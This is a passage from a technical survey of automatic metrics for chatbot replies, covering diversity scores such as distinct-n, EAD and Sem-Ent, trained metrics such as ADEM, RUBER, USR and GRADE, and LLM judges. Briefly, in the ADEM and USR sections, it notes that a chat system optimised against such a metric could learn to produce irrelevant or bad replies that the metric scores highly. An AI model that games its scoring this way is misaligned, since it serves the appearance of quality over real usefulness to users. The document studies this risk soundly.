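In the film subtitles, 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know", which is high for a single phrase but far below its share of the output. The phrase is overproduced because Seq2Seq picks the reply T that is most probable given the message S, which favors replies that many people word the same way. Suppose a fifth of people dodge a question about their age with "I don't know" and the others are spread evenly over 50 ages. Each age then has a probability of 1.6%, so the dodge, at 20%, is the most probable reply even though most people answered the question. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) gives the same explanation in general terms, saying that dull replies resemble one another more than interesting ones do.

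The remedy subtracts a penalty for replies that would be probable after any message:

score(T) = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second version, MMI-bidi, takes a long list of Seq2Seq's most probable replies and re-ranks it, partly by how well each reply predicts the message. "I don't know" could follow almost any question, so it moves down the list. Li, Galley and colleagues decided against judging the result by perplexity, since they had designed the method to avoid the most probable replies.

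### How distinct-n works

Distinct-n pools all the replies that a system gives on a test set:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

Here are three sets of three replies:

| Replies | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| i don't know / i don't know / i love dogs | 5/9 = 0.56 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| i don't know / know don't i / i love dogs | 5/9 = 0.56 | 6/6 = 1 |
| purple seven under / lamp quickly bread / cat of window | 9/9 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |

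In the first set, "i" occurs three times and "don't" and "know" twice each, so the nine words include five different ones. Scrambling the second reply raises distinct-2 to its maximum, and random words get the maximum on both scores. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) requires a reliable diversity metric not to give high scores to shuffled words or nonsense words. Distinct-n fails this requirement because it doesn't consider the context, or even whether the reply is a sentence.

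The original paper divides the number of different word pairs by the total number of words. The first set therefore has a distinct-2 of 4/9, or 0.44, and no set of three-word replies can exceed 0.67. Later papers often divide by the total number of pairs instead, so two published distinct-2 scores may not be comparable.

The first experiment with distinct-n showed that a system can score high and still give poor replies. Li, Galley and colleagues compared MMI-bidi with other systems on Twitter conversations. For each of 1,000 messages, five crowd workers chose the better of two replies or declared a tie. The last column shows their average preference for MMI-bidi.

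| System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 | Human preference for MMI-bidi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.11 |
| Seq2Seq, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.08 |
| Machine translation | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 | 0.29 |
| Machine translation, re-ranked | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 | 0.28 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 | – |

Among the neural systems, those with higher distinct-n tended to give better replies. But the two systems based on machine translation had the highest distinct-n and lost to MMI-bidi by the widest margins, even though the workers were told to prefer specific replies over generic ones. A very low distinct-n is a useful warning that a system keeps repeating itself. Above that level, a higher score could mean that the replies are more interesting or that they are less coherent.

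### Length bias and the correction

Distinct-n also falls as replies get longer, because every additional word raises the total but only words that have not occurred before raise the number of different words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, trace this objection to psychologists who used the same ratio in the 1940s to study the language of children with communication disorders, where the score fell the more a child talked.

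The effect is large even when only reply length changes. Suppose a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of 30,522, each equally likely, and writes 2,000 replies. If the replies have five words each, distinct-1 will be about 0.85. At 20 words each it will be about 0.56, although the program is no less varied. Writing four times as many five-word replies would lower the score just as much, because only the total number of words matters here. A distinct-1 score on 1,000 contexts is therefore not comparable with one on 6,740.

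Liu, Sabour and colleagues replace the total in the denominator with the number of different words that such a random program would be expected to produce. The chance that one randomly drawn word is not a particular vocabulary word is (V − 1)/V. The chance that this vocabulary word is missing from all C words is that fraction to the power C. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that it occurs at least once, and multiplying by V gives the expected number of different words. Expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD, is

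EAD = N / (V [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]),

where N is the number of different words in the replies, C the total number of words in them and V the size of the vocabulary. For the random program, EAD is about 1 at either length.

The published result for AdaLabel, a system that Wen, Luo and Mou later retested on the cleaned DailyDialog, illustrates the correction. AdaLabel gave about 5,800 replies averaging 11.30 words, so C is 65,540. Its distinct-1 was 3.96%, which means about 2,595 different words. With V at 30,522, the size of BERT's vocabulary, the expected number of different words is 26,957. EAD is 2,595/26,957, or 9.63%, which matches the published value.

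The correction nearly vanishes when C is far below V, because random draws then rarely repeat a word and the expected number of distinct words is almost C. For ten replies of 12 words each, that number is 119.8 out of 120. Real replies repeat words such as "the" and "i" even in a set this small, so the length bias remains, but EAD barely corrects it. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses EAD on sets of ten outputs and, for longer n-grams, raises the vocabulary size to the power n. With BERT's vocabulary, V for word pairs would be about 932 million. Even with almost 60,000 random draws, the number of pairs in AdaLabel's entire output, only about two repeats would be expected, so EAD would be practically identical to distinct-2.

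Some words are also far more common than others in real language. Liu, Sabour and colleagues assume that the expected number of distinct words in real language grows roughly in proportion to the number in random draws. This assumption held well on film subtitles and Reddit, but on Twitter EAD still declined as texts got longer. They recommend checking EAD at several lengths on the training data before relying on it.

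### Agreement with people across ten systems

Liu, Sabour and colleagues tested both scores on ten systems trained on DailyDialog. For each system, crowd workers rated the diversity of 100 groups of 15 replies.

| Correlation with human ratings | distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, ten systems | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Spearman, ten systems | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Pearson, without AdaLabel | 0.34 | 0.40 |

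The last row was recalculated from the published scores. AdaLabel's distinct-1 of 3.96% is far above the next highest, 2.38%, and AdaLabel also had the highest human rating. Without AdaLabel, the Pearson correlation between distinct-1 and human ratings halves to 0.34. With nine systems, the 95% interval for that value is roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so the data give little evidence of whether distinct-1 can rank the other systems.

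Most of the improvement in Spearman correlation comes from two systems, CE and Face. Their distinct-1 scores are almost equal, at 1.67% and 1.63%, but Face's replies are longer, averaging 10.62 words to CE's 8.29. Face scores higher on EAD, 3.79% to 3.31%, and the workers also rated it higher, 5.26 to 4.14 on a ten-point scale. The correction should fix this kind of error, but two systems are not much evidence. On film subtitles, the improvement was smaller, from 0.62 to 0.65.

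The instructions to the workers also favored EAD. They defined lexical diversity as the use of many different words, but ruled out simply counting them because new words are harder to add as a sentence gets longer. The workers were in effect estimating what EAD calculates. Their ratings show that EAD captures variety of vocabulary at a given length, but not that people would notice or value this variety in a conversation.

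### Several replies to one context

*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) distinguishes test set diversity, the variety of a system's replies across a test set, from multi-response diversity, the variety of its replies to the same message. A system that gives the same excellent reply every time it sees a given context can do very well on test set diversity but has no multi-response diversity.

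Researchers often measure multi-response diversity with Self-BLEU, which is the average BLEU score of a system's replies to a context when each reply is scored against the others as references. For "i don't know", "i don't know" and "i love dogs", BLEU-2 is 1 for each of the first two and 0 for the third, so Self-BLEU is 0.67. A lower score means more variety. According to *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), an unrelated measure that compares a system's output with its input is also called Self-BLEU.

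Gupta and colleagues tested such scores on 100 DailyDialog contexts, with sets of five replies from their systems. Three workers per set first marked which replies suited the context and then rated how much the replies differed in meaning. For comparison, the study included a score that uses the extra references. For each reference r, it takes the system reply y that matches it best, and averages over all M references:

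recall = (1/M) Σ max d(y, r),

where the maximum runs over the system's replies and d is BLEU-2 or another overlap or embedding score. A system gets a high recall if, between them, its replies cover most of what people would have said.

| Score | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| distinct-2 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| distinct-3 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Self-BLEU-2, subtracted from 1 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
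| Recall with BLEU-2 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Recall with vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.23 |

A low Self-BLEU normally means high variety, but Gupta and colleagues subtracted it from 1 before computing the correlations, so a higher score means more variety, as it does for distinct-n. The negative correlations in the table therefore all mean that people saw slightly less diversity in the sets that these scores rated as more diverse.

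The rating procedure probably explains much of this. The workers first set aside unsuitable replies, so five replies with no words in common and no connection to the conversation could get a high distinct-2 and a low human rating. Recall avoids this problem because an irrelevant reply rarely matches a reference. But like BLEU, it depends on the references, and its correlations are low, at about 0.2.

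### Form and meaning

Two studies on DailyDialog report very different Spearman correlations for distinct-1, 0.42 in one and 0.02 in the other. Part of the gap arises because Liu, Sabour and colleagues averaged over 100 groups for each system, which removes much of the noise, while Gupta and colleagues compared individual sets of five replies. The raters also judged different things, vocabulary in one study and meaning in the other.

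In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) separate diversity of content from diversity of form. They asked crowd workers to write replies to questions such as "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The replies "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" differ in content, while "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ in form but convey nearly the same thing.

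They used two tests. In the first, a language model produced sets of ten replies at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable words. A metric passes if its scores rise with temperature. In the second, workers wrote five replies with content as varied as possible, then picked one and reworded it five times. A metric should score the varied sets higher than the reworded ones. The table shows Spearman correlations for dialogue replies. Distinct-n is averaged over n from 1 to 5, and Sentence-BERT compares whole replies by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

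| Measure | Temperature test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI Diversity | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| NLI Diversity, weighted by confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Distinct-n is better than people at detecting a change of temperature but much worse at detecting a change of content. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the wording. The content correlations look low partly because the correct answer has only two values, so even a metric that separated the two groups perfectly would have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.87, unless many of its scores were tied. The best cut-off sorts 67% of the sets correctly for distinct-n, 79% for Sentence-BERT and 81% for human ratings.

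Quality also affects how people judge diversity. In a pilot study, raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of replies when the replies were poor. Tevet and Berant therefore had workers rate the quality of a reply first and then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Gupta and colleagues had instead included suitability in what they wanted to measure.

The two rows for NLI Diversity come from Stasaski and Hearst. A natural language inference model compares every reply with every other reply to the same context, in both directions:

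NLI Diversity = Σ s(uᵢ, uⱼ),

where s is 1 if reply uᵢ contradicts uⱼ, −1 if it implies it and 0 otherwise. Three replies give six comparisons. Two contradictions, three neutral results and one implication would add up to 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The weighted version multiplies each 1 or −1 by the probability that the model gives to its verdict.

NLI Diversity's correlation of 0.62 on the content test is close to that of human ratings, but the intervals for Sentence-BERT, both versions of NLI Diversity and human ratings all overlap, so their order is uncertain. Contradiction is also a narrow measure of diversity. If someone mentions a new dog, asking its name and telling a story about one's own cat are quite different replies, yet the pair would probably count as neutral and add nothing to the score. Stasaski and Hearst tried counting neutral pairs as diverse, and the correlation on the content test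 fell to 0.24. The number of implications alone had a correlation of −0.65 with human ratings on that test, as strong as the full score's 0.63. Most of the useful information seems to come from detecting when two replies say the same thing.

The difference between form and meaning also appears in real systems. Stasaski and Hearst had two chat models write five replies to each context in DailyDialog++. DialoGPT started with a distinct-n of 0.95 and BlenderBot with 0.61. In a separate run scored by NLI Diversity, DialoGPT had 4.11 and BlenderBot −5.55, which means that BlenderBot's replies implied one another more often than they contradicted one another. Distinct-n cannot detect this repetition because it measures only variety in wording. Among human reply sets to these contexts, the 90th percentile of distinct-n was 0.98, which leaves little room at the top of the scale.

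### Sem-Ent: diversity of meaning across a test set

NLI Diversity covers replies to one context. If a system gave the same five contradictory replies to everyone, it would still score highly. Han, Kim and Chang (2022), in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, instead measure how widely a system's replies range over a whole test set. They turn the replies in DailyDialog's training data into vectors with a language model and group similar vectors into 20 clusters. They then assign each of the system's replies to a cluster and compute the entropy of the shares:

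Sem-Ent = −Σ p(j) log p(j),

where p(j) is the share of replies in cluster j. The score is 0 if all replies fall into one cluster and log 20, or about 3.0, if they are spread evenly. A version of BlenderBot trained on DailyDialog scored 2.55, equivalent to using about 13 clusters equally. DailyDialog itself is uneven, with almost half of its training replies in the five largest clusters, which are full of lines like "You're welcome" and "Thank you".

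Han and colleagues compared eight set-ups, combining two models with four ways of choosing words. For each pair of set-ups, workers compared replies to ten DailyDialog contexts and chose the more diverse set. The researchers converted these choices into one score per set-up.

| Measure | Pearson with human diversity |
|---|---|
| distinct-1 | −0.04 |
| distinct-2 | 0.26 |
| distinct-3 | 0.35 |
| Entropy of three-word runs | 0.70 |
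| Sem-Ent | 0.81 |

This is a system-level comparison on DailyDialog, like that of Liu, Sabour and colleagues, but here distinct-1 has almost no correlation with human judgment. The level of comparison therefore can't fully explain why distinct-1's results vary. What people are asked to judge probably matters more. Chance may also play a part, because with eight set-ups the 95% interval for −0.04 runs from about −0.7 to 0.7, and with ten systems the interval for 0.67 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Sem-Ent's interval is roughly 0.25 to 0.96, so its lead over the entropy of three-word runs may also be due to chance.

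Sem-Ent shares a weakness with distinct-n, since a system that answered every message with a random line from the training data would score well on both. Han and colleagues advise using Sem-Ent only together with a measure of coherence.

### Sameness in the replies of language models

Word-counting measures are still used. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports distinct-1, distinct-2, Self-BLEU and a version of Self-BLEU based on BERTScore for sets of continuations of a dialogue. It removes duplicate continuations first, which can hide the repetition that distinct-n was meant to detect. If a model wrote "i don't know" nine times and "i love dogs" once, distinct-1 over all ten would be 5/30, or 0.17. After removing duplicates, it would be 5/6, or 0.83.

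Other researchers count different answers instead of different words. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier to group equivalent outputs, comparing each output with the earlier ones. The score is the number of groups divided by the number of outputs. If the classifier groups "i don't know" with "no idea" but not with "i love dogs", the three outputs form two groups and score 0.67, while their distinct-1 is 0.88. This measure is also called Distinct. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to measure variety of meaning and Self-BLEU to measure variety of wording.

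Recent studies also test whether different models give the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. These are single requests rather than conversations, but they raise the same one-to-many problem. The researchers turned each response into a vector and measured similarity as the average cosine between pairs. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a social media page.

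These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Random pairs of responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this only as a guide to the scale. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

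Models concentrate on a few ideas. In the new experiment, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models involved a river. But people have used that image since antiquity, and neither study includes human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of them. Chat researchers are better placed because the human replies that Gupta, Sai and their colleagues collected for DailyDialog contexts date from before such models were in wide use.

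Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether a different prompt makes the metaphors more varied. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank of the pooled responses from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the responses' vectors spread over. The effective number of ideas, as sorted by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. That count is uncertain because the language model could not assign many of the more unusual responses to any idea. Still, the gap suggests that vector-based measures can rise with new wording even when the ideas stay much the same.

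## Metrics trained to score replies

A trained metric is a model that learns to score replies from examples of good and bad ones, unlike BLEU and distinct-n, which are fixed formulas. Some developers train the model on human ratings. Others use ordinary conversations, treating each recorded reply as a good example and a line from another conversation as a bad one.

### Learning from ratings: ADEM

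In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) collected one crowdsourced rating, from 1 to 5, for each of 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter contexts. Two search systems, an HRED model and a person had each supplied one reply per context. The researchers trained their metric, ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model), on 2,872 of the replies and kept 616 replies to unseen contexts for testing.

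ADEM turns the context, the reference and the system's reply into vectors c, r and r̂, using a network that had first learned to chat. The score is

score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β.

The term with the matrix M measures how well the reply fits the context, and the term with the matrix N measures how well it fits the reference. The constants α and β put the initial scores between 1 and 5. Training adjusts M and N to minimize the squared difference between the score and the human rating, with a penalty on large values in either matrix.

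On the test replies, ADEM had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the ratings, against 0.120 for BLEU-2. Versions that used only the context or only the reference each reached about 0.36, so both inputs help. Reply length alone had a correlation of 0.27 with the ratings, higher than BLEU-2's. Lowe and colleagues therefore balanced the training data by length, so that ADEM would not simply score replies by their length.

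They also found that BLEU's results in the 2016 test were inflated. Every utterance in that Twitter data began with a speaker marker, and BLEU counted matches on these markers. Without them, BLEU-2's Spearman correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.065, and none of the overlap scores had a significant correlation.

A metric is only useful if it can score replies from systems that were not in its training data. Lowe and colleagues left each source of replies out of the training data in turn and tested ADEM on that source alone. The average correlation was 0.130, and for one of the search systems it was 0.027. Part of the drop occurs because replies from a single source vary less in quality than replies from several sources. In later tests on PersonaChat-based replies from other systems, the correlations were near zero or slightly negative.

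### Reversed sentences and a stock reply

*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested ADEM on Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average, and then on altered versions of the same replies.

| Reply | Mean ADEM score | Scored above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 48.7% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47.0% |
| Only the nouns | 2.73 | 50.6% |
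| Most words replaced by synonyms | 2.83 | 68.0% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 86.9% |

The original replies' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.34. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that ADEM rarely gives extreme scores, and attributed this to the squared error, which heavily penalizes extreme scores that are wrong. A narrow range is harmless by itself, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The more serious problem is that a reversed sentence scored higher than the original about half the time. ADEM was trained on replies by people and chat systems, which probably included few reversed sentences, so the training did little to teach it to score them low.

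Sai and colleagues also point out that the formula makes the score a linear function of the reply's vector for a given context and reference. If a bad reply's vector lies halfway between those of two good replies, its score must be halfway between theirs.

They then searched a large collection of tweets for replies that ADEM would score highly. People rated 250 of these replies 1.9 out of 5 on average. A chat system trained to maximize ADEM scores could therefore learn to give irrelevant replies.

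### RUBER, step by step

Ratings are expensive, and a metric trained on them may only learn the habits of the systems that people rated. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, avoided them by training on 1.4 million message-reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese forum. RUBER scores a reply as follows:

1. It compares the reply with the reference. Each word has a vector, and RUBER takes the largest and the smallest value in each dimension. For two words with the vectors (0.2, −0.5) and (0.7, 0.1), the largest values are (0.7, 0.1) and the smallest (0.2, −0.5), which together form one vector of four numbers. The cosine between the reply's vector and the reference's is the referenced score.
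2. It compares the reply with the message it answers. A neural network reads both, turns each into a vector and produces a number between 0 and 1, the unreferenced score s.
3. It rescales both scores to the range from 0 to 1, by subtracting the lowest value of that score and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest.
4. It combines the two, for example by averaging them.

Only the network in step 2 needs training. For each message q with its real reply r, Tao and colleagues drew a random reply r⁻ from elsewhere in the data and minimized

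loss = max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻)).

The loss is zero once the real reply scores higher than the random one by at least the margin Δ. With a margin of 0.5, scores of 0.7 for the real reply and 0.4 for the random one give a loss of 0.2, so training adjusts the network. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give no loss.

If the reference is "yes i really love dogs" and the system replies "absolutely they are wonderful animals", the reply gets a BLEU of 0. A metric that averages rescaled scores for similarity to the reference and fit with the message would give the same reply 0.6 if those scores were 0.4 and 0.8. A good reply can therefore score well without resembling the reference.

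Nine volunteers rated replies from a search system and a Seq2Seq model. RUBER's Pearson correlations with their ratings were 0.46 for the search system and 0.45 for Seq2Seq, compared with 0.22 and 0.00 for BLEU-2. The unreferenced score alone reached 0.43 and 0.41, so most of the gain came from comparing the reply with the message. Tao and colleagues call the result near-human because the volunteers' scores correlated at only 0.49 and 0.47 on average. But if these are correlations between single volunteers, the average of all nine ratings is far more reliable, and a perfect metric should correlate with it at about 0.95.

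In *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings*, Ghazarian, Wei and colleagues (2019) introduced BERT-RUBER, which improved on RUBER by giving each word a vector that depends on its sentence.

### USR: several qualities and a regression

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) scores replies without comparing them to a reference reply. It has two main parts, both built on the language model RoBERTa. The first tests how natural the wording is by hiding each word of the reply in turn and measuring how well RoBERTa predicts it from the rest. The second estimates the probability that the reply is the real one rather than a random one, given the context and the persona.

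This second estimate should also penalize dull replies. "I don't know" fits so many contexts that it appears among both the real and the random replies in training, so the model learns to give it a probability of about 0.5. In practice, the effect varied by dataset. USR's Spearman correlation with ratings of interestingness was 0.46 on Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations about given facts, but only 0.02 on PersonaChat.

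USR combines its parts into one score using a regression fitted to human ratings, so it is not fully unsupervised, despite its full name (unsupervised and reference-free). On PersonaChat, the combined score had a Spearman correlation of 0.469 with overall quality, compared with 0.481 for the real-or-random estimate alone and 0.112 for BLEU-2. The abstract gives the 0.481 figure as USR's correlation.

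### GRADE: harder wrong answers

Random replies are easy to reject because they are nearly always off topic. A model can do well in training just by checking whether the reply is on topic, without learning what makes an on-topic reply good or bad.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE*, made the task harder by training their metric on DailyDialog with wrong replies that resembled the real one in wording or meaning. GRADE combines BERT's encoding of the context and reply with a graph that links each keyword in the context to each keyword in the reply. The weight of each link is 1 divided by the number of steps between the two words in ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations.

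For GRADE, the choice of wrong replies mattered more than the graph. Its average correlation on DailyDialog over five training runs was 0.281, which fell to 0.254 without the graph and to 0.215 with random wrong replies. SSREM, another successor to RUBER, uses four harder wrong replies per context, according to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020).

GRADE can still give a high score to a poor reply because the reply is on topic. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reply would have suited an earlier turn but not the last one. Its keywords matched the conversation, and both GRADE and BERT-RUBER scored it highly.

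### The rated collections

Mehri and Eskenazi built a widely used collection of rated replies from PersonaChat. For each of 60 contexts, they gathered five replies: the recorded one, a new one written by a human, and one from each of three systems (a Seq2Seq model, a language model and the key-value memory network). Three dialogue researchers rated all 300 replies for overall quality and five narrower qualities. The new human replies averaged 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality, the recorded ones 4.36 and the best system's 3.47. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that the new replies scored higher than the recorded ones because their writers were thinking of a single reply, while the original speakers cared about the whole conversation. They left out the recorded replies when testing metrics, leaving 240.

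Huang and colleagues' collection has 1,200 replies. Two systems generated 300 of them for DailyDialog contexts, and four systems generated 600 for contexts from ConvAI2, the competition version of PersonaChat. Eight to ten crowd workers judged how coherent each reply was with the two turns before it. Zhao and colleagues also released a set of rated replies for each of the two datasets in 2020. Mendonça and colleagues list both sets among the 14 collections that the organizers of DSTC10, a competition for chat metrics, pooled for development.

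### One metric, very different results

Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics on ten such collections. The table gives some of the turn-level Pearson correlations they found. HolisticEval is a metric whose developers had people rate 200 replies that a simple Seq2Seq model generated for DailyDialog contexts. DEB is a BERT model trained on the hand-written misleading replies in DailyDialog++.

| Metric | PersonaChat (USR's set) | ConvAI2 (GRADE's set) | DailyDialog (GRADE's set) | DailyDialog (HolisticEval's set) |
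|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.135 | 0.003 | 0.075 | – |
| METEOR | 0.253 | 0.145 | 0.096 | – |
| ADEM | −0.141 | −0.060 | 0.064 | – |
| RUBER | 0.131 | −0.027 | −0.084 | – |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.266 | 0.309 | 0.134 | – |
| USR | 0.440 | 0.501 | 0.057 | 0.589 |
| GRADE | 0.358 | 0.566 | 0.278 | 0.678 |
| DEB | 0.291 | 0.426 | 0.337 | 0.584 |
| HolisticEval | 0.087 | −0.030 | 0.025 | 0.670 |

USR appears to work well on ConvAI2 but not on GRADE's DailyDialog set, where its correlation with human ratings is close to zero (0.057). With 300 replies, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.06 to 0.17, so chance can't explain the gap between the two sets. DailyDialog itself can't explain it either, because USR reached 0.589 on the other DailyDialog set.

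Yeh and colleagues suggest that the systems generating the replies matter, because weak systems make obvious mistakes that are easy to detect. This would explain the high correlations for the simple Seq2Seq replies in HolisticEval's set. The contexts in that set are also only one turn long.

Huang and colleagues tested the same two types of system on DailyDialog and ConvAI2 and asked raters the same question. For the system that generates its own replies, GRADE's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.358 on DailyDialog and 0.606 on ConvAI2, even though GRADE was trained on DailyDialog. Something about the DailyDialog replies makes them harder to score, but it isn't clear what.

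Metrics also tend to do well on their developers' own collections. HolisticEval scores 0.670 on its own set and close to zero on the other three. Its developers may have adjusted it to that set or designed it around faults they had seen there. The collections also differ in what raters judged, with some rating overall quality and others only coherence. A new metric that beats the others on one collection may therefore rank near the bottom on another.

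Small differences between metrics on the same collection are also unreliable. Huang and colleagues report an average correlation on DailyDialog of 0.294 for GRADE and 0.284 for BLEURT, a metric trained on ratings of translations. But GRADE's average over five training runs was 0.281, which would put it just behind BLEURT.

### Stronger systems and misleading replies

GRADE and USR transferred poorly to better chat systems. On conversations with the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku, Yeh and colleagues measured turn-level correlations of 0.134 for GRADE and 0.114 for USR. On DSTC9, which has 2,200 conversations between real users and the best systems of the time, GRADE's system-level correlation was −0.674, meaning it tended to give higher scores to the systems that people liked less.

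Zhong and colleagues introduced UniEval, a more recent trained metric, in 2022. It has a language model answer yes-or-no questions about a reply, such as whether it is coherent. In the 2025 test in *DRE*, UniEval's Pearson correlation was 0.103 on DailyDialog++ and 0.192 on PersonaChat, well below BLEU-1's 0.303 and 0.331.

The test may have been especially hard on UniEval, because its many adversarial replies can earn undeserved high scores from a metric based on the link between context and reply. The researchers also trained a small model on suitable and misleading replies of the same kinds, and its correlations reached 0.73 on DailyDialog++ and 0.71 on PersonaChat. Trained metrics can evidently recognize the kinds of bad replies they were trained on, but nobody knows in advance what mistakes the next chat system will make.

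### What improved over BLEU

The best of these metrics clearly improved the scoring of single replies. On the ConvAI2 replies, GRADE accounts for about 32% of the variation in human ratings and BLEU-4 for practically none. On GRADE's DailyDialog set, however, GRADE accounts for only about 8%, no more than BLEU-2 did with five references in Gupta and colleagues' study, which used different replies. The older trained metrics often did no better than word-overlap metrics. METEOR beat both ADEM and RUBER on all three collections that have references.

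USR and GRADE also need no reference reply. They can therefore score replies in a live conversation, where there is no reference, and they don't penalize a good reply for differing from one.

Mehri and Eskenazi recommend using USR alongside human evaluation to choose between versions and settings of a system during development. They advise against using it to claim that one system is better than another. They also warn that its scores may be inaccurate for systems that pick replies in much the same way as USR scores them, since such a system would choose replies that USR scores highly, including bad ones.

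## Large language models as judges of dialogue

A trained metric learns from examples what a bad reply looks like, so it can fail on faults that the examples don't include. Since 2023, many researchers have instead described the faults in words to a large language model and asked it for a rating. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. It needs no reference reply or rated examples, and a researcher can change what it measures by rewriting a few lines of text. It is also cheap. *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) reports that GPT-4's ratings cost about one US cent per reply and estimates that a person's would cost 30 cents.

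### From prompt to score

The prompt usually states the task, defines the qualities to rate, sets a scale and includes the conversation. In *DRE*, the judge gives a single number between 0.0 and 5.0 that covers naturalness, coherence, engagingness and grounding in the facts. Mendonça and colleagues asked for yes-or-no verdicts on fluency, coherence and common sense, followed by an overall rating from 1 to 5. Their example of incoherence is someone who says they are flying to London for the first time and later mentions an earlier visit. Their example of poor common sense is drinking coffee as a summer refreshment, which is debatable because people drink iced coffee. These definitions affect how the judge rates a conversation, so two studies of "common sense" may not measure the same thing.

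Some prompts also describe the borderline cases. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), a benchmark for dialogue judges, lists eight faults and explains when to mark each one and when not to. For example, a judge should mark a cold answer to someone in distress as lacking empathy, but not a neutral answer that suits the situation.

A single rating on a five-point scale is coarse, and many replies end up with the same score. G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by averaging. The model first turns the definitions into a list of evaluation steps, which become part of the prompt. It then rates the same reply many times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. In the version that Mendonça and colleagues ran, it answered 20 times. If p(r) is the share of answers that give the rating r,

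score = Σ r × p(r).

Suppose that, of 20 answers, 12 give a reply 4 points, six give it 3 and two give it 5. The average is 3.8, which distinguishes this reply from one that received a 4 every time, whereas a single answer would most likely have been 4 for both. The average of a second set of 20 answers would typically differ from the first by one or two tenths of a point.

Researchers who have access to the model's probabilities can skip the sampling. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, runs the model once, reads the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 at the point where the answer would begin, and applies the same formula. Either way, averaging only removes the randomness in the model's answers, so it doesn't correct an error the model makes consistently, such as overlooking a contradiction all 20 times.

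The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *DRE*'s tests on DailyDialog++, GPT-3.5's scores had a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.447 with a G-Eval prompt and 0.632 with a prompt by Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee.

### High correlations on DailyDialog++ and PersonaChat

The best Pearson correlations in *DRE* were 0.753 on DailyDialog++, with Claude 3 as the judge, and 0.752 on PersonaChat, with Gemini. Both came from combining the language model with a small model that the researchers had trained on suitable and misleading replies, rather than from the language model alone. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR all stayed below 0.4 on the same replies.

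The small model turns the context and the reply into vectors. It then produces a distance between them, s_d, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a probability that the reply is suitable, s_p. These combine into

s_c = 1 − s_d + s_p.

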